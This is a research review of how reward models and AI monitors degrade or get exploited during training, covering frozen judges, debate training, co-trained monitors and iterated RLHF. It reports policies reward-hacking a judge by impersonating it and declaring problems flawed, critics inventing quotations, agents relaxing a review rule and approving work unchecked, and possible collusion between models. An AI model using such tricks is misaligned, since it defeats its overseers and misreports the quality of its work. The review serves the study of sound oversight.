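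Suppose three models give one response scores of 4, 4 and 1, and all give another response 2.5. The first response has the higher average, 3 to 2.5, but the second has the higher minimum, 2.5 to 1. The second also scores higher, 2.5 to 2, if half the variance is subtracted from each average, since the first response's scores have a variance of 2 and the second's have none.

Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement between human raters. In best-of-*n* sampling with up to 12,500 responses, plain averaging still led to overoptimisation, but the two cautious rules did not. Under reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty (weight 0.01) to prevent it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the policy's final quality.

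An ensemble cannot catch an error that all its members share, and these five started from the same pretrained model and were trained on the same pairs. If the data lead all five to reward long answers, the cautious rules will not catch the mistake.

### A frozen judge and a policy that outgrows it

Google DeepMind has tested a frozen monitor in a setting closer to current practice, where an older or smaller language model judges a more capable one. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as its judge. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and reward hacking means exploiting errors in the reward. The judge could solve 66.7% of the validation problems itself. The model being trained started slightly below that and soon overtook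 it.

For each solution, the researchers asked the judge eight times whether the final answer was correct, and used the share of "yes" answers as the reward. They had the true answers but used them only for measurement.

They measured the judge mainly by the Matthews correlation coefficient, the ordinary correlation between its verdicts and the truth when both are written as 0 or 1. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts all 70 and rejects 20 of the 30 wrong ones, the coefficient is 0.76. If the policy then learns to disguise its mistakes, so that the judge rejects only 5 of the 30, the coefficient drops to 0.35, though the judge is still right 75% of the time.

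With the frozen judge alone, the reward rose throughout training while the judge's correlation with the truth steadily fell. The policy's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined. When Kenton and colleagues used the true answers as the reward instead, accuracy peaked at 77.3%. A developer without an answer key would not see the peak, and would probably train past it because the reward was still rising.

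The policy learned crude tricks. It inserted comments that imitated the judge, used authoritative language and declared problems flawed. It impersonated the judge or another participant in about 90% of its solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Training on a fifth of the problems made the hacking appear sooner. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a trick for fooling the judge works on almost any question, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to each question. If so, even a few exploitable training problems could teach the policy to use such a trick everywhere.

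### How a trained critic helps a frozen judge

The researchers then added a critic. The policy writes a solution, a second copy of the policy argues that the solution is wrong, and the frozen judge reads both before deciding. If the judge favours the solution in six of its eight verdicts, the solver receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Both roles share parameters, so every update trains the policy to solve problems and to find faults in solutions. Only the solver's first answer matters when people later use the model.

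The judge's parameters never change, but it receives better evidence. It can check the specific step the critic objects to instead of searching a long solution for a mistake on its own. The critic also gets more reward for exposing whatever trick the solver is using, which makes the trick less rewarding for the solver. This account is plausible but not established. Kenton and colleagues say they lack a detailed explanation of why the judge stays reliable.

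With the critic, the judge's correlation with the truth stayed stable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level instead of falling. The gain of about two percentage points closed 45% of the gap between training with the frozen judge alone and training with true answers. This estimate comes from three runs with the judge alone, four with the critic and one with true answers. The stability matters more than the gain, because a developer without true answers cannot tell when to stop training.

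To keep training stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate by three quarters in the debate runs, and only half of each batch trained the solver. Slower training could explain some of the delay in hacking.

Training the critic alongside the solver seems essential. In preliminary experiments, a frozen critic did no better than no critic. Changing the judge's task did not help either. Hacking came faster when the judge compared two solutions instead of assessing one, and asking the solver for short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy.

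Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. The critic gave this judge less protection than it gave the normal judge, but letting the solver answer the criticism raised accuracy almost to the level of the normal judge with a critic. The solver's answer made no difference with the normal judge.

### When the critic exploits the judge

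A critic rewarded for winning can also learn to win unfairly. When there was no limit on the length of its objections, the critic made them longer and longer and soon won almost every debate, because the judge tended to favour longer arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. The solver was losing almost every debate whatever it wrote, so it got little reward for being right.

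The researchers therefore penalised critiques over a set length and tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words. The limits kept the contest balanced but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. The critic still quibbled over the wording of problems and used bold type and capital letters, and it invented quotations from the solution when facing the weakened judge. Telling it to be honest and to confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because training rewarded it for objecting.

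In a concurrent study, Wells and colleagues found more of this behaviour and less of the benefit. They also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. The solver became more accurate, but the judge became less reliable as the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues point to difficulty as a possible reason for the different results. The model in the Wells study, Qwen3-30B-A3B, could already solve most of its problems, and Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues restricted its reasoning to 768 tokens. Because the critic had little left to learn about mathematics or about finding real errors, persuasion may have been its easiest way to improve.

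The system's accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse. If a harsh judge lowers the score of every answer to a problem by a similar amount, the error cancels when the training update compares those answers. A fall in the judge's agreement with the truth is therefore a warning but does not prove that the system is getting worse.

Kenton and colleagues expect debate to scale better than updating a reward model during training, because debate uses the policy's own abilities to help the judge, and the critic improves as the policy does. A reward model can learn from new outputs only if someone can label them correctly, which gets harder as the outputs become more sophisticated. But the researchers did not compare the two approaches experimentally, and as the policy improves, the critic also gets better at misleading the judge.

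The critic also shares the solver's parameters, so it probably shares many of the solver's misconceptions. A critic trained on true answers learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but learned only slowly to convince the frozen judge of the right verdict. Debate also depends on both sides trying to win. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that already misaligned models could collude to fool the judge, so they propose starting debate training before that is likely.

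## Why might training the two together erode the monitor's independence?

A frozen monitor goes stale, so an obvious remedy is to keep training it alongside the system. The worry is that the monitor will then pick up the system's mistakes and stop catching them. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. If a monitor's errors become more correlated with the system's, the monitor catches fewer of the system's errors.
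2. When the two train together, the system influences what the monitor learns.
3. That influence makes the monitor's errors more correlated with the system's.
4. Nothing else in the training offsets this.
5. Therefore, training the two together makes the monitor catch fewer of the system's errors.

Premise 1 holds only if the monitor's accuracy stays the same. Suppose the system is wrong on 20% of cases. A monitor that is also wrong on 20%, independently of the system, misses 20% of the system's errors. Now suppose more training cuts the monitor's error rate to 5% but raises the correlation to 0.3. By the formula for P(both wrong), the monitor now misses about 18% of the system's errors and rejects under 2% of good outputs instead of 20%, so it is more useful even though it is less independent. *Agreement or Disagreement in Noise-tolerant Mutual Learning?* (2022) describes the same pattern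 in pairs of classifiers trained together on partly mislabelled data, whose accuracy rose while their predictions converged.

Premise 2 is true almost by definition, but it covers two kinds of influence. The system may only determine which outputs the monitor learns from, or it may also affect which of them the monitor learns to classify as correct. CodeScaler's labels came from tests, so only the first kind of influence was possible.

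Premises 3 and 4 depend on how the system influences the monitor. The monitor may learn from labels that the system influenced, training may reward the two for agreeing, or the two may share parameters. Scores from successive monitors also may not be comparable, so a decline can go unnoticed.

### A toy model

A toy model with made-up numbers shows why the source of the labels matters. The truth is 0, the system starts at 1 and the monitor starts at 0.2, so both are wrong but the monitor is much closer. Each training step moves the system halfway to the monitor's current position, and any change to the monitor happens at the same time.

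If the developer freezes the monitor, the system moves to 0.6, then 0.4, then 0.3, and settles at 0.2, where it has the same error as the monitor.

Suppose the monitor now moves halfway to the system at each step, as it might if it learned from the system's own judgments. After one step both are at 0.6. Because they agree, neither moves again, and the monitor's error has tripled. The system has improved, but it is three times as far from the truth as it would have ended up with a frozen monitor.

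In the final case, the monitor moves halfway at each step towards the midpoint between the system's position and the truth. Its first step takes it to 0.35, further from the truth than it began, and its error does not fall below 0.2 until the sixth step. But the monitor and the system then both continue towards 0.

| What the monitor does | After 1 step | After 8 steps | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
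| Stays frozen | system 0.60, monitor 0.20 | system 0.20, monitor 0.20 | both 0.2 |
| Learns from the system | both 0.60 | both 0.60 | both 0.6 |
| Learns half from the system, half from the truth | system 0.60, monitor 0.35 | system 0.18, monitor 0.13 | both 0 |

Updating the monitor gave both the best result and the worst, so the source of the labels matters more than whether the monitor is updated. Even a small share of truth in the target eventually brings both errors to 0, but slowly. The errors halve about every four steps when the target is half truth, and about every 280 steps when it is 1% truth.

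The outside labels can also be wrong. If they are all off by 0.3, the errors of both the monitor and the system approach 0.3, and the developer would have done better to freeze the monitor. Updating the monitor is better than freezing it in the long run only if the labels' error is smaller than the monitor's original error.

The model leaves out a lot, including random noise in the labels. It gives each network a single position, whereas a real monitor may copy the system's errors on one kind of task and correct them on another. It also leaves out selection, so the system approaches the monitor but never finds outputs that the monitor overrates.

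### Labels that the system influenced

In an older line of research, "co-training" means having two classifiers label data for each other, not training a monitor and a system in one run. *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms* (Wang and Zhou, 2017) traces this method to a proof by Blum and Mitchell that two weak classifiers can teach each other to almost any accuracy if they use separate sets of features that are independent once the true label is known. For example, one classifier might read a web page and the other the text of links to that page.

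Classifiers that always agree have nothing to teach each other. Each is then effectively learning from its own guesses, which is called self-training. Wang and Zhou proved that a classifier is likely to improve if, on average,

disagreement with the other classifier > the other's error rate + half its own initial error rate

If both classifiers are wrong on 20% of cases, they must disagree on more than 30% for mutual teaching to be guaranteed to improve them. With two possible labels and independent errors, they would disagree on 32%, which is just enough. A correlation of only 0.1 between their errors lowers this to 28.8%, and the guarantee no longer applies. Classifiers may still improve without meeting this condition, but the condition shows how much mutual teaching relies on independent errors. Wang and Zhou also proved that disagreement and error rates level off after a number of rounds,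 so the classifiers stop improving.

Yu, Han and colleagues (2019), in *How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?*, studied a similar method for training on data with wrong labels. Each of two networks picks the examples it fits most easily, which are more likely to have correct labels, and the other network trains on them. The networks start with different random parameters, so at first they filter out different errors. They converge during training and lose this advantage, even though nothing rewards them for agreeing. *Where is the Bottleneck of Adversarial Learning with Unlabeled Data?* (2019) found that after 350 passes through the data, the difference between two co-trained networks had fallen almost to zero and they could no longer correct each other's mistakes.

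Yu and colleagues kept their networks from converging by training them only on examples where their predictions differed. This preserved the benefit when combined with the original filtering, but disagreement alone did not protect the networks from wrong labels, because two networks can disagree when both are wrong.

Language models show the same problem when their own majority vote supplies the labels. In *CoVerRL*, Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model this way on mathematics. At first about 95% of the rewards were correct, although only about 70% of the majority answers were. Rewards can be correct more often than majority answers because a wrong answer that differs from a wrong majority still correctly receives no reward. If 30% of the attempts at a problem share the wrong majority answer, only those attempts and any correct ones are rewarded wrongly. But training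 makes the attempts more alike, and once 90% of them share that answer, at least 90% of the rewards for the problem are wrong. Across all problems, the share of correct rewards fell to about 80%. The decline took time, which may explain why *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* found little harm from majority labels after only twenty steps of training.

However, premise 3 is not true in general, because labels from the system do not always make a monitor worse. Pan and colleagues also had the model check its own solutions, and trained it to accept the majority answer and reject the rarest one. The share of wrong solutions that it filtered out rose from about 22% to nearly 50%, while it wrongly discarded only about 5% of correct ones. The training probably helped because the majority was right on most problems, so the model learned ways of checking that also worked on some problems where the majority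 was wrong.

### Rewards for agreement

A system and a monitor that earn reward by cooperating can develop a private code. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with tiny networks. A "prover" sees a 0 or a 1 and sends one symbol to a "verifier", which has to name the number. The prover can send one symbol only when the number is 1 and another only when it is 0, so either symbol proves the number. It can send the remaining symbols in both cases.

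In the cooperative version, training rewards the prover when the verifier is right. The two can then use any of the unrestricted symbols to mean 1, and the verifier is accurate as long as the prover is honest. Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and trained the prover to make it answer 1 every time. The verifier then got every 0 wrong. In the adversarial version, the prover argued for 1 from the start, whatever the truth, and the resulting verifier made no mistakes in the same test. The results were nearly identical on a task where the prover points the verifier to part of a small image. (Anil and colleagues report the cooperative verifier's failure as a precision of zero. But it still recognised every 1, so the figure must be the share of 0s it got right.)

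Both verifiers trained jointly with a prover and learned from true labels, so the difference in their provers' rewards explains their different results. This qualifies the toy model's lesson, because outside labels correct a monitor only on cases that arise in training. The cooperative prover never sent a misleading symbol, so its verifier never learned to reject one.

The outcome also depends on whether the prover or the verifier adapts to the other. Anil and colleagues proved that if the prover commits to a strategy first, its best option is to send uninformative messages. If the verifier commits first, its best strategy is to accept a valid proof of every true claim and reject every proof of a false one. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) extends the second result to cases where the solution being explained may be wrong.

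A reward for being right can also push a monitor towards agreement. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which two AI agents each do a task and then review the other's work. An agent may accept the work only after receiving its complete log, but the logs are typically 3,000 to 17,000 characters long and the agents can exchange only about 1,000 characters per episode. The rules therefore permit only rejection. After each episode, both agents receive 10 points for every verdict that matched whether the work was actually correct.

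The paper's first proposition follows directly. If a reviewer has no evidence and the other agent's work is correct with probability *p*, then

expected points from accepting = 10*p*

expected points from rejecting = 10(1 − *p*)

Accepting earns more points on average whenever *p* is above one half. In this game *p* was about 0.87, so accepting earned an average of 8.7 points and rejecting earned 1.3. This result depends on the evidence being unavailable and on the reviewer being scored on whether the verdict is correct rather than on whether they followed the rule.

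A reviewer that always accepts is right 87% of the time, but it is wrong whenever the other agent is wrong. The score therefore favours the least independent reviewer possible. Learned monitors normally see the output they judge, but one that cannot follow difficult proofs can also score well by approving them all if most are correct.

The agents in the game did drift this way. With Qwen3.6-27B, both agents accepted without the log in 65% of episodes over a ten-episode game, but never in the first. They learned this from feedback carried forward in memory, often after writing themselves a note that relaxed the rule. Their parameters did not change, so this is evidence about the incentive rather than joint training. Luo and colleagues argue that using the same score as a training reward would reinforce the same behaviour.

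They also show that penalising harmful approvals is not a robust fix. Suppose a right verdict earns 1 and a wrong one −1, with an extra penalty λ for accepting bad work. Accepting without evidence still pays more if

*p* > (2 + λ)/(4 + λ)

To make rejection worthwhile, the penalty has to exceed about 11 at *p* = 0.87, 36 at 0.95, and 196 at 0.99. A penalty large enough for today's system may therefore be too small for a better one.

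Luo and colleagues instead made the reward depend on evidence. A reviewer without the log earns 0 for rejecting and −1 for accepting. A reviewer with the log earns 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Without the log, rejecting is now better whatever the value of *p*. After training with this reward, both agents accepted without the log in only 1% of episodes on new task sequences. This worked because a simple program could check whether the log had arrived. Luo and colleagues say their method does not cover rules whose evidence takes judgment to assess.

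### Shared parameters

Some developers use one network as both system and monitor. *Sci-CoE* (2026) trains a model to solve scientific problems and to write strategies for verifying solutions. The main joint stage uses no true answers. Each training batch in that stage contains examples of both tasks, so every update changes the parameters that both roles use.

Sharing parameters could spread errors between the solver and the checker even if each has its own labels. If training makes a false belief more likely to appear in the model's answers, the same change may make the model more likely to accept that belief when it checks an answer. This is plausible, but sharing parameters is not enough to cause it, since the checker that Pan and colleagues trained improved while sharing every parameter with the solver.

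*PROVE* gives direct evidence that training one role affects the other. Luo and colleagues' agents used the same parameters to do tasks and to review them. After four updates that trained only their reviewing and communication, the agents solved 80.8% of their tasks, down from 85.8% before training. When the researchers also rewarded correct task answers, the agents solved 86.7%, and they approved each other's work without evidence in 8.3% of episodes instead of 25.0%. Separate rewards from outside the model can therefore limit the interference. The experiment measured lost skill but did not test whether the two roles came to make the same errors.

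### Scores that are no longer comparable

A developer may not notice that a monitor has deteriorated, because each update changes the monitor as well as the system it measures. Only the differences between a reward model's scores are meaningful, so the developer may learn nothing about the system from a rise in the average score from one version to the next.

Suppose the developer in the toy model judges the system by its distance from the monitor. When the monitor learns from the system, this distance falls from 0.8 to 0 in one step, which looks like perfect performance. If the developer instead used a saved copy of the original monitor, still at 0.2, the distance would be 0.4. The developer could then detect the problem, but not the copy's own error of 0.2.

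Tong and Yu (2026), in *Bypass Observation*, compare frozen and jointly trained monitors. They propose an "observer" that turns the activations of a language model's intermediate layers into readable predictions without feeding them back into the model's computation. These predictions could still be used to compute a training reward. Tong and Yu argue that a frozen observer gives more stable measurements, but that the model could learn activations that score well without reasoning any better. With joint training, the observer and model could also adapt to each other, so that the score improves while behaviour does not. They consider this the greater risk because the observer can change along with the model it measures. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, so it gives a reason for concern but no estimate of how often this happens.

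They recommend training the observer while the model is frozen, and not letting one observer both create the training targets and judge whether they are correct. They also recommend checking the observer's scores against task success and independently trained observers. But the training material they suggest includes reasoning written by the model itself, so the observer's labels would not be independent of the model even though the model stayed frozen.

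Even a verifier's accuracy against true answers can be misleading during joint training. Anil and colleagues point out that the verifier may be relying on a "tell", a quirk of the prover's messages that happens to give away the answer. They therefore judged each verifier by freezing it and training the prover further against it.

### A monitor that never changes is a fixed target

Defenders of joint training reply that a frozen monitor's errors stay the same throughout training, so the system can learn to exploit them. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) found that a static verifier made more and more errors as the system learned, while joint updating reduced them. In the toy model, a system trained with a frozen monitor can never get closer to the truth than 0.2.

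*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, conditionally supports this reply. It recommends updating the monitor to counter distribution shift, but warns that without outside information the monitor and the system it oversees can settle on "shared shortcuts". In URPO, an earlier system cited in the survey, rewards generated entirely by the model often failed to produce a reliable internal judge, so human preference data remained necessary. The survey also describes adversarial methods, which train the monitor against the system's latest exploits and do not need new human labels at every step.

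The reply therefore defeats premise 4 only where something in the training corrects the monitor, such as outside labels or a reward for exposing errors. Without that, a retrained monitor may be no harder to exploit than a fixed one. If the system finds a trick that fools the monitor, and its own judgments then help label the new training data, the updated monitor may learn to approve the trick.

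## Does retraining the monitor between rounds keep it accurate?

Developers can correct a monitor with outside labels, and a convenient time to do so is between rounds of the system's training. In the experiments so far, a monitor retrained this way stays more accurate than a frozen one. But its accuracy falls again within each round, and the system still influences what the monitor learns, because the system writes the outputs that people label.

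### One round

When the monitor is a reward model, researchers call this procedure iterated RLHF, short for reinforcement learning from human feedback. A round has four steps:

1. The latest system writes two or more responses to each of a set of prompts.
2. An outside judge, traditionally a person, picks the better response in each pair.
3. The developer fits a reward model to these choices, often together with the choices from earlier rounds.
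4. The developer trains the system against the new reward model, which stays frozen until the next round.

Sampling from the latest system counters drift, because the monitor trains on the kind of text it will have to score. It also lets the judge mark down new exploits. If the system has learned to use a phrase that the old monitor overrates, responses with that phrase will appear among the new pairs. Reweighting the old pairs, as Ackermann and colleagues did, can't give the judge new responses to assess.

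### Pong rallies and weekly updates

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents using people's choices between video clips of one or two seconds. They updated the reward model while the agent was training, so their method was closer to co-training than to retraining in separate rounds. They also tested the method without these updates by collecting all the labels at the start of training, with labels that came from each task's real score instead of from people.

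The agents did poorly because their behaviour changed as they learned, and a reward model fitted to their early behaviour captured only part of the goal. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and they repeated the same rally indefinitely. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to give feedback throughout training.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) brought regular updating to language models. They had noticed that their reward models became less reliable at high scores, and suspected that the training data contained too few good responses. Roughly every week, they had crowdworkers compare responses from their best current policies. They then added these comparisons to the old ones and trained new reward models and policies. Reinforcement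 learning tends to make a policy's responses more alike, so they deployed several versions at once to keep the data varied.

Bai and colleagues found that their iterated policies were better, but those policies also had more data and better training settings. They therefore ran a controlled comparison with 52-billion-parameter models. One reward model learned from about 44,000 comparisons of responses from early models. The other learned from the same number, split equally among early models, models that used best-of-*n* sampling, and the iterated policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the second reward model. Since the amount of data and the settings were the same, the source of the comparisons must explain the difference.

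Retraining did not keep the monitor's accuracy constant. The final reward model agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of comparisons between early models' responses, 70% of those from best-of-*n* sampling and 67% of those from the iterated policies. It had trained on all three kinds, so outdated training data probably doesn't explain the drop. Bai and colleagues think good responses are harder to tell apart. A fall in accuracy on new outputs is therefore not enough to show that the monitor is out of date.

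### Four rounds with a simulated rater

The most systematic study of iterated training is Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi's *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). Like Gao and colleagues, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 410 million, and the other reward models had 70 million or 160 million. The prompts came from AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions for simulating this kind of training.

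In each round, the latest policy generated two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model chose between them. The researchers trained a new reward model on the choices and then trained a policy against it for 6,000 steps, with a very weak KL penalty. They ran four rounds for each design, usually with eight random seeds, and tested the policies on 2,000 instructions not used in training.

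After one round, which amounts to using a frozen monitor, the gold score rose and then fell steeply, becoming negative once the KL divergence from the starting policy passed about 200 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A reward model's zero point is usually arbitrary, so the steep fall matters more than the sign. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even at high KL divergence if the researchers restarted the policy from its original version each round. The gap between the reward model's score and the gold score also narrowed from round to round, so the improvement came at least partly from a better monitor.

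### What to carry over from earlier rounds

By the fourth round, a developer has four sets of comparisons, four reward models and several versions of the policy. Wolf and colleagues compared ways of using each of these.

They tried training on all the data collected so far, on only the latest set, and on a mixture of all the sets cut down to the size of one. Training on everything worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats, and the mixture did slightly better than the latest set alone. According to *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025), mixing old comparisons with new ones keeps the reward model from forgetting what it knew, although that method's labels do not come from an outside source.

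Much of the advantage of keeping the comparisons from every round is probably due to quantity. By the fourth round, the reward model had 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000, and Gao and colleagues had found that reward models learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000. Wolf and colleagues did not test 4,000 comparisons that all came from the original policy, so their best result could be due to fresher data, more data, or both. But monitors trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons held up much better than the first-round monitor, which was also trained on 1,000. Together with the controlled comparison by Bai and colleagues, this is good evidence that fresh comparisons help even when their number doesn't increase.

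The researchers also combined reward models from several rounds by taking their average score, taking their lowest score, or averaging their parameters into a single network. With 70-million-parameter models, averaging the scores or the parameters did about as well as using the latest model. This may be because averaging dilutes corrections. If only the fourth model has learned to penalize a trick, the three older models' scores can outweigh its score. With 160-million-parameter models, taking the average or lowest score worked considerably better, and by the fourth round both methods came close to the results of pooling all the data. Both also take more compute, because every reward model has to score every response.

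The choice of starting policy made the biggest difference, and restarting from the original policy in every round was the most reliable option. When the researchers instead kept training the latest policy, the mean gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Results improved every round when they combined the data in the same way but restarted the policy.

They also tried a compromise, which averages the parameters of two policies:

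new start = (1 − η) × previous start + η × previous final policy

An η of 0 restarts the policy from the same point every round, and an η of 1 continues the latest policy. With an η in between, results improved steadily over the four rounds, and more so with larger reward models, but did not catch up with those of a full restart. The advantage over a full restart is that the policy keeps some of what it learned in earlier reinforcement learning instead of losing all of it.

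### Why the gains flattened and some policies never recovered

For most designs, the gains became small after three rounds. Wolf and colleagues observed that improvements shrank as the reward model approached the gold model, which left less to correct. Each round also adds proportionally less data. The second round doubles the number of comparisons, but the fourth adds only a third. Aouad and colleagues give a formula in which the achievable gain depends on the square root of log *M*. Under this formula, the second round raises the achievable gain by about 5% and the fourth by less than 2%. The formula doesn't account for how fresh the comparisons are, so it is only a rough guide.

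Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds in every design. The researchers looked for it by rescaling both models' scores to the same mean and standard deviation, then measuring the distance between the two distributions. In every round, the distance rose again once the policy had moved well beyond the responses that the reward model had learned from, and it rose fastest in the first round. Retraining therefore makes the monitor lose accuracy more slowly, but each new monitor still has the usual problems of a frozen monitor because it stays fixed while the policy trains against it. The measure may also miss some errors, since two models could have the same overall distribution of scores while ranking individual responses differently.

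Further rounds are also not guaranteed to settle on a good monitor. Theorists call a model "performatively stable" if retraining it on the behaviour it caused produces the same model. Repeated retraining converges quickly to such a model under certain conditions, including that a small change in the model causes only a small change in behaviour. Wolf and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning generally violates this condition, because a slightly different reward model can lead to a very different policy. Even a stable monitor would be fitted only to the outputs of the policy trained against it, and could be wrong about other outputs.

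The policies that never recovered had all carried something over from an earlier round in which they overoptimised. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure of continued training to falling entropy, meaning that the policy's responses had become too alike. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that the policy sometimes produces, so if the policy always uses the same trick, there is nothing better to reinforce, however good the new monitor is. The KL penalty does not help, because it measures distance from the policy at the start of the current round and no longer pulls the policy back towards the original. Similar responses are also poor training data for the monitor, because when both responses in a pair contain the trick, the judge's choice between them does not show whether the trick is bad.

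Even the compromise start could not recover the seeds that had overoptimised most severely. A developer who wants to continue from the latest policy therefore needs to stop each round before the policy overoptimises severely, and Kenton and colleagues' experiment showed that the monitor's own score does not indicate when this is about to happen.

### How the design affects independence

The labels in this experiment are independent of the reward model and the policy because the gold model never changes. Each new reward model starts from the same pretrained checkpoint with a new, random final layer, so it takes no parameters from the previous reward model or the policy. If it makes the same mistakes as the previous reward model, the cause must be the data, the shared checkpoint or the limits of a small network.

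Restarting from the original policy each round restores independence from optimisation, because that policy has never trained against any reward model. A policy carried over from the previous round has trained against earlier reward models that probably resemble the new one, so it may already produce outputs that the new one overrates. This could be another reason why restarting works better, though Wolf and colleagues did not test it.

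The experiment did not measure whether the errors of the policy and reward models became more or less alike over the four rounds. A rising gold score does not settle this, since a monitor can become more accurate and less independent at the same time. The models may also have shared blind spots from the start, because they all come from the Pythia family of open models.

The simulated rater is also more reliable than a real one, because the gold model defines the truth and so makes no mistakes. A person may be misled by the same confident tone that wrongly raises the monitor's score, and would then label the trick as good in every round. The networks were also all tiny by current standards, and a more capable policy might find tricks that are harder to label.

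### Correct labels and a wrong lesson

The system has some influence over the monitor even when the rater is perfect. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) demonstrated this with a larger policy, Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers first trained the policy to answer prompts containing the words "can you" with either a good response that mentioned "AI" or a poor one that did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked four responses to each prompt, and the researchers trained a reward model on the best and worst of the four. In 41% of these pairs, only the better response mentioned AI, while only the worse one did in 0.12%.

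When two responses had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word "AI" 79% of the time. But the reward model trained on its rankings gave the response with "AI" the higher score 77% of the time. A ranking shows which response is better but not why, and in this data the word was correlated with quality. Training against the reward model raised the share of responses that mentioned AI from 19% to nearly 100%. Human raters would not have prevented this, since a survey that used the same procedure found a similar imbalance.

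Hahm and colleagues then tried iterated training. They kept all the past data and restarted from the initial policy each round, the two choices that had worked best for Wolf and colleagues. The word spread as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first. It spread more slowly in the fourth, and in the fifth the researchers had largely suppressed it, but the quality of the responses then improved more slowly too.

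The delay arose because, by the end of the first round, the best policy mentioned AI in almost every response, so both responses in most new pairs contained the word. Such pairs provide no evidence against using the word and only dilute the earlier pairs that favoured it, which takes several rounds. Fresh labels would probably have worked faster if the new pairs had included good responses without the word, but the policy rarely wrote any.

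A more independent monitor did not solve the problem. Hahm and colleagues took four reward models that other groups had trained, all of which preferred responses without the word "AI" when the content was similar. Using these models to choose the best of several responses still made the word more common, because they correctly picked the policy's better responses, and those were the ones that contained it. The researchers planted this link between quality and bias deliberately, and they say it is an open question whether ordinary training produces one. The link would not need to be widespread, though, since mixing in 5% of pairs with this link to ordinary data was enough to produce the effect.

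### When retraining reinforces an error

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that retraining can even reinforce the errors it is meant to correct. Ordinary training treats the reward model as fixed, although the policy's outputs will soon become its training data. The researchers derived the extra term that a policy's reward would need in order to account for this. In a simplified form, for a reward model that learns to predict true quality directly, the corrected reward is

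*r* − γ(*r* − *U*)*s*

where *r* is the monitor's score for an output, *U* is its true quality, γ sets the strength of the correction, and *s* measures how much training on that output would change its score. The correction penalises outputs that the monitor overrates and favours those it underrates. Exploiting an overrated output is short-sighted, since its score will drop once the monitor has learned its true quality.

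In a small simulation with a known optimum, ordinary iterated training first approached the optimum and then drifted away, while training with the correction reached it. The drift was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent true quality. A plausible reason is that a network that can't fit everything may fit the latest outputs at the expense of others, and the policy can then move to outputs the reward model now scores too highly. A larger reward model greatly improved ordinary iterated training.

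Gauthier and colleagues also trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model over 500 short rounds. On 817 questions, a judge from another model family preferred the corrected policy in 63% of the comparisons that were not ties. This correction requires knowing the true preference for every candidate response. A practical version estimates the correction from how the monitor's scores changed at its last update, and the judge preferred the resulting policy in 55% of comparisons.

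These results do not show that retraining is worse than freezing, because the experiment had no frozen monitor for comparison. The researchers also trained only the reward model's final layer, which limits what it can learn and makes the failure more likely. The practical correction is also risky, because it favours outputs whose scores rise after retraining, even when they rise because the monitor learned an error from bad labels.

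### Production use and the price of fresh labels

Large developers already train in rounds, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that they update the preference data and reward models as they go. Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed public account of 15 successive versions of a model for chatting with fictional characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In each cycle, Meta collected new conversations, had annotators compare responses, and used the comparisons to train reward models with 70 billion parameters, about 400 times as many as the largest that Wolf and colleagues used.

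The researchers tested eight of the versions on real users for a week each, and seven increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in engagement breadth and 19.4% in engagement depth. These tests don't depend on the reward model, and they show that the loop can keep working for many rounds at scale. It is unclear from them how much retraining the monitor contributed, because the data, the policy and the training methods also changed. Engagement also differs from correctness, since people may enjoy talking to a model that is wrong.

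Nie and colleagues guarded against misleading comparisons like those in the "AI" experiment. They filtered out pairs whose responses differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model would not learn to reward these features. This filtering works only for features the developer has thought of.

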